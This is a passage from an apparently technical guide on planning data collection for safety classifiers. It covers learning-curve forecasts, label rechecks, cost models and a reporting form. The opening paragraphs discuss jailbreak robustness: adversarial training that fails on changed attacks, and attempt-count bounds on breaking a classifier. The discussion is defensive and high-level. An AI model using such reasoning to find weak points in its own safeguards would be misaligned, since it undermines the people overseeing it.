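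In the adversarial training experiments, protection against a strong attack carried over well to a weaker one. When the researchers changed the attack slightly, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. When they changed it more, no model of any size kept its protection reliably. The success curve measured on the original attack did not show this loss. The retrained detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* also missed most machine-generated attacks of kinds that were not in its training data.

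A forecast for one family of attacks is still useful because it gives an upper limit on how many attempts an attacker needs. It can therefore show that a classifier is weak, but not that it is strong. If a known method is likely to succeed within 500 attempts, nobody needs more than about 500, and the classifier is weak whatever else attackers invent. If the known method would need a billion attempts, the classifier may still be weak, because a different method might need only ten.

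To forecast new attack methods, a team would need a record of how long skilled people took to find each earlier one. The published record is thin, since Anthropic's comparison contains 21 high-risk vulnerabilities spread over four designs, and the AI Security Institute's fortyfold increase comes from comparing two models. Automated tools also helped the experts who broke Anthropic's third design, so a curve fitted to the hours that people needed in 2025 may not describe attackers who have better tools.

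## Deciding whether to keep collecting data

In the running example, a classifier trained on 4,000 examples has an error of 8.2%. Suppose the team needs 6%. It can collect more of the same data, collect different data, fix its labels or policy, or change the model.

| Action | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|
| Collect more of the same data | The last doubling cut the error by more than the noise, and the classifier does about as well on new batches as on the random test set |
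| Collect different data | The error is much higher on new batches or in one category, or adding examples of one kind helps far more than adding others |
| Fix labels or policy | Experts disagree with many of the test labels that the classifier got "wrong" |
| Change the model | Another design does better with the same examples, or the curve is flat well above the best possible error |

Several of these can be true at once. The team should recheck labels or train another model first, because it can do either within days, while doubling the data would take 13 weeks at 300 labels a week.

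### Checking the labels and the model

The classifier disagrees with the labels on 820 of 10,000 test items. Suppose experts recheck 200 of these and find that 80 of the labels, or 40%, are wrong. That suggests about 328 of the 820 apparent errors aren't real. The experts should also recheck 200 items where the classifier agrees with the label. If four of those labels are wrong, about 184 of the other 9,180 items are hidden errors. The corrected error rate is then about 6.8%, while checking only the apparent errors would give 4.9%. Four is a small count, so the team should recheck more of the items where the classifier and label agree before relying on this figure.

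Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, did a similar check on Laya, a model that picks one of several named options for a message, such as the department that should handle it. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training examples. A second language model gave a different label to 3.5% of the test items. Laya got about 140 of the 1,065 test items wrong, but only 15 of those had disputed labels. Counting either label as correct raised accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%, so disputed labels were not the main source of error.

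Khan and Misri also deliberately corrupted the training labels. With 20% of labels replaced by random wrong ones, accuracy fell to 83.5%, which Laya could have reached with about 1,100 clean examples. When the wrong label was always the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell to 79.4%, equivalent to training on about 455 clean examples. These are single runs, so the clean-example equivalents are rough.

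Relabelling may not always be better value than collecting more data. Doubling the randomly corrupted data from 1,413 to 2,818 examples raised accuracy by 3.8 points, and using correct labels for all 2,818 raised it by another 3.4. The doubling took about 1,400 new labels, while correcting the full set would mean rechecking all 2,818. If a recheck costs as much as a new label, the new examples were better value. But only 548 labels were wrong, so relabelling would cost less if the team could find the suspicious ones without rechecking everything.

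Comparing models on the same examples requires no new labels. In Khan and Misri's study, Laya was 21 points ahead of a simple classifier based on word and letter sequences with 143 examples, but less than a point ahead with the full set. On messages in several languages, the simple classifier finished ahead, at 78.3% against 74.5%. A team that kept buying labels for Laya on that task would have spent money improving the weaker model. The training method can matter as much as the choice of model, as it did in Meta's moderation study.

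### Choosing which data to collect

More examples may not help in the category with the highest error, even if it seems the obvious place to spend money. In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) tested a way to choose which data to collect for robots that learn from demonstrations. For each pair of conditions, such as lighting and camera position, they removed the relevant demonstrations from the training data and added them back in steps. They fitted a power law to the robot's overall success rate across these steps, then spent the budget on the pair with the largest forecast gain.

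With 100 extra demonstrations, this method averaged a 66.9% success rate on five simulated tasks. Dividing the demonstrations equally among the conditions gave 55.4%, and collecting them all in the condition where the robot did worst gave 58.5%.

A safety team could hold its other data fixed and plot overall error against the number of, say, hacking examples. Because the curve tracks overall error, it also shows whether hacking examples help or harm the detection of weapons requests. The method needs several training runs per category, and it can't produce a curve for a category that has no examples yet.

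### What a 6% error would cost

If the labels prove reliable, no other model does better, and new batches look like old ones, the remaining question is how many more examples to buy. In the running example, three candidate curves all pass within 0.4 points of the measured errors.

| Curve | Error with 8,000 | Error with 16,000 | Examples needed for 6% | Further weeks of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
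| No floor | 6.8% | 5.7% | About 13,000 | About 30 |
| 5% floor | 7.2% | 6.6% | 40,000 | 120 |
| 7% floor | 7.8% | 7.5% | Unreachable | Unreachable |

If the team commits to 40,000 examples and the error rate has no floor, the team will buy about 27,000 labels it doesn't need. If it commits to 40,000 and the floor is 7%, it will spend more than two years collecting data and still miss the target. If it commits to 13,000 and the floor is 5%, it will end up with an error rate of about 6.8%.

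Buying 4,000 labels and then refitting the curve is safer. The reviewers produce 300 labels a week under either plan, so the check in week 13 requires little beyond the training runs. An error above 7.5% would favour the 7% floor over the 5% one. With 10,000 test items, noise would make the check point to the wrong floor about one time in seven. After the number of labels doubles again, neighbouring curves are 0.9 percentage points apart, more than three times the standard error.

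Suppose a label costs $10, and the team gives the curve with no floor a 30% chance, the one with a 5% floor 50%, and the one with a 7% floor 20%. Committing to the 36,000 more labels needed to reach 40,000 examples costs $360,000. If the team buys in stages, it spends $90,000 if there is no floor, $360,000 if the floor is 5%, and $40,000 if the floor is 7% and the team stops at 8,000 examples. The expected cost is $215,000. If the team needs 16,000 examples to recognize the 7% floor, the expected cost rises only to $231,000. Both plans have an 80% chance of reaching the target.

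The one good reason to commit earlier is that new reviewers take about two months to train, so a team that may need to label faster can't wait for a perfect forecast before hiring.

Khan and Misri also concluded that distant forecasts are unreliable. Their fitted ceiling was 99.9%, although a second labeller had matched only 96.5% of the test labels. They write that "the reliable statement is local", and estimate that 100 more examples would add about 0.11 points. Even that may be optimistic, since measured accuracy fell by 0.2 points over the last 710 examples, a change within the noise.

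### Published methods for planning purchases

A small error in forecast accuracy can cause a large error in the estimated number of labels needed, because the learning curve is nearly flat where it crosses the target accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues showed in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) that small errors in a fitted power law can lead a team to collect far too much data or far too little.

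To fall short less often, they add a correction factor, tuned by trial and error on past tasks, so that the team collects more data than forecast. They also collect the data in several rounds and refit after each.

Near the floor, even a small safety margin requires many more examples. If the team in the running example aimed for 5.8% to be sure of reaching 6%, it would need 62,500 examples on the curve with a 5% floor, instead of 40,000.

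A fixed correction ignores what labels and failure cost. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, add those costs. Let c be the price of a label, P the penalty for missing the target, q₀ the current number of examples and F(q) the probability that q examples are enough. With only one round, the team chooses q to minimize

c·(q − q₀) + P·(1 − F(q))

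A team should keep buying labels as long as one more label raises the chance of meeting the target by at least c/P, where c is the price of a label and P is the loss from missing the target. For a startup that pays $1 per image and would lose $1 million if its detector missed the target, another image is worth buying if it raises that chance by at least one in a million.

With the three curves and labels at $10 each, a team making a single purchase should buy nothing and stay at 4,000 examples if the penalty is below $300,000. It should buy enough labels to reach 13,000 examples if the penalty is between $300,000 and $540,000, and enough to reach 40,000 if it is higher.

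Learn-Optimize-Collect estimates F by repeatedly resampling the measured points and refitting the curve. When data is collected over several rounds, it minimizes the expected cost of all the remaining purchases. The table shows the range of results across six image tasks when the penalty for failure is very large.

| Method | Rounds | Trials that missed the target | Spending above the minimum when the target was met |
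|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 1 | 36–100% | 0–124% |
| Plain power law | Up to 5 | 6–86% | 0–86% |
| Learn-Optimize-Collect | 1 | 4–60% | 16–203% |
| Learn-Optimize-Collect | Up to 5 | 0–29% | 3–84% |

A team that collects exactly as much data as it forecasts it will need will miss its accuracy target about half the time, even if its forecasts are right on average. Extra rounds of collection help less than expected, because each new forecast can also be slightly too low. These results come from simulations that took accuracy from an interpolated curve, so they leave out some of the noise in real training.

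The method also handles several kinds of data with different prices, such as labelled and unlabelled images. It usually missed the target less often than extrapolation did, but a single round could be wasteful. In one setting with two kinds of images, it spent on average more than 40 times the minimum.

Collecting data in several rounds lets a team correct an underestimate of how much it needs, but not an overestimate, because it has already paid for the extra labels. Jain and colleagues found that overestimation was the bigger danger with only about five images per class. The power law estimated about 40 times the data needed on one set of aircraft photographs, and more than 1,000 times on three other datasets. On a set of pet photographs, it estimated only a fifth of what was needed.

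They limit each purchase to the range where the forecast is still fairly certain, with three standard deviations equal to at most five percentage points. Together with their piecewise power law, this limit cut the purchase for the aircraft photographs to about twice the amount needed. Five points is too loose for the running example, where the error is only 8.2%. Three standard errors in that example are about 1.2 points at 8,000 examples and 3 points at 64,000, so a limit of 1.2 points would allow one doubling.

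In *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) compare ways of choosing which medical images to label to reach a target performance. They fit a learning curve for each method, reject any method whose fitted ceiling is below the target, and estimate how many labels the others need. They also report how much these estimates change if the target is five points higher or lower.

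The last step is useful because people often revise targets. In the running example, which has an error floor of 5%, reaching an error of 6.5% takes about 18,000 examples, while reaching 5.5% takes 160,000, or ten more years of labelling.

Rejecting a method because of its fitted ceiling is riskier. In Machnio and colleagues' tests on skin lesions, one method had a fitted ceiling of 54.7% but reached 68.7% with all the labels. Most of the other methods had a fitted ceiling of 100% on the same task, but none scored above 76%. A low fitted ceiling is a good reason to investigate before buying more data, but it isn't enough to justify abandoning a method.

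Collecting too much data can also be a legal problem when the examples are personal data, such as users' posts. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (2021) proposes refitting the learning curve as data arrive and stopping when the gains no longer justify collecting more. It connects this rule to the European Union's data protection law, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose it is used for.

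### Unequal costs and the intended threshold

Mahmood and colleagues apply the same penalty whether a model misses its target by a tenth of a point or by ten points. This suits a strict launch requirement. Otherwise, a team can assign a penalty to each missed harmful input and each wrongly blocked user.

In the first example of a classifier at two thresholds, the lower threshold prevented 15 misses but added 135 wrongful blocks. The lower threshold is therefore better if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful block.

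A plain error rate implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. If the test set has the same share of harmful examples as real traffic, the two errors count equally. If half the test set is harmful but only 1% of real traffic is, a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. The team should check that this ratio is close to how much worse it believes a miss is.

The benefit of more labels also depends on the threshold. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful inputs a month and each miss costs $1,000. If doubling the data cuts the false negative rate from 11% to 10% at the same false positive rate, the classifier will catch ten more harmful inputs a month, which saves $10,000. If the labels cost $40,000, they pay for themselves in four months. At a stricter threshold, the same labels might bring a much larger or smaller gain.

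A metric that summarizes performance over all thresholds can be badly misleading, as Meta's results show. When Liu and colleagues changed how they read scores on their third task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose only from 0.77 to 0.89. Someone forecasting only the area could have thought the original version was nearly ready.

A team can use a similar calculation to decide when to stop searching for test cases that the classifier gets wrong. *AdaStop* (2026) stops labelling when the share of recent items that reveal a mistake falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a mistake. With $10 labels and a value of $200 per mistake, the team would stop when fewer than one in 20 recent items reveals a mistake. In tests on image classifiers, the method found 65–84% of the mistakes while saving 70–91% of the labelling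 budget. It assumes that mistakes become rarer as the search continues, so a team should start again when a new kind of attack appears.

### A form for reporting a forecast

A written record lets other people check a forecast and see when it no longer applies. This record covers the next purchase in the running example, with invented details where the example has none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
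| Metric and threshold | Error rate at a score of 0.5, the planned launch threshold, on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless test posts; the target is 6% |
| Latest measurement | 8.2% with 4,000 training examples (11.4% of harmful posts missed, 5.0% of harmless posts flagged) |
| Data source and dates | User posts from January to November 2026, with labels from expert reviewers under version 3 of the policy |
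| Formulas tried | Power law with a fitted floor, with no floor and with a 7% floor; no change from the last measurement |
| Forecast | 7.2% with 8,000 examples |
| Interval | 6.4–8.0% from measurement noise alone; 6.8–7.8% across the three power laws |
| Examples needed for 6% | Unknown: 13,000, 40,000 or unreachable, depending on the floor |
| Backtest | A fit to 1,000 examples or fewer gave 8.6% at 4,000, a miss of 0.4 points; assuming no change missed by 3.1 points |
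| Assumptions about later data | Same mix of posts, same policy and no machine-written examples |
| Assumptions about attackers | Nobody changes their posts to get past the classifier; the forecast does not cover deliberate evasion |
| Decision | Buy 4,000 labels and refit; if the error is above 7.5%, pause buying and recheck the labels and the model |
| Redo by | March 10, 2027, when the new labels are due, or sooner if the policy, the sources of posts or the attacks change |
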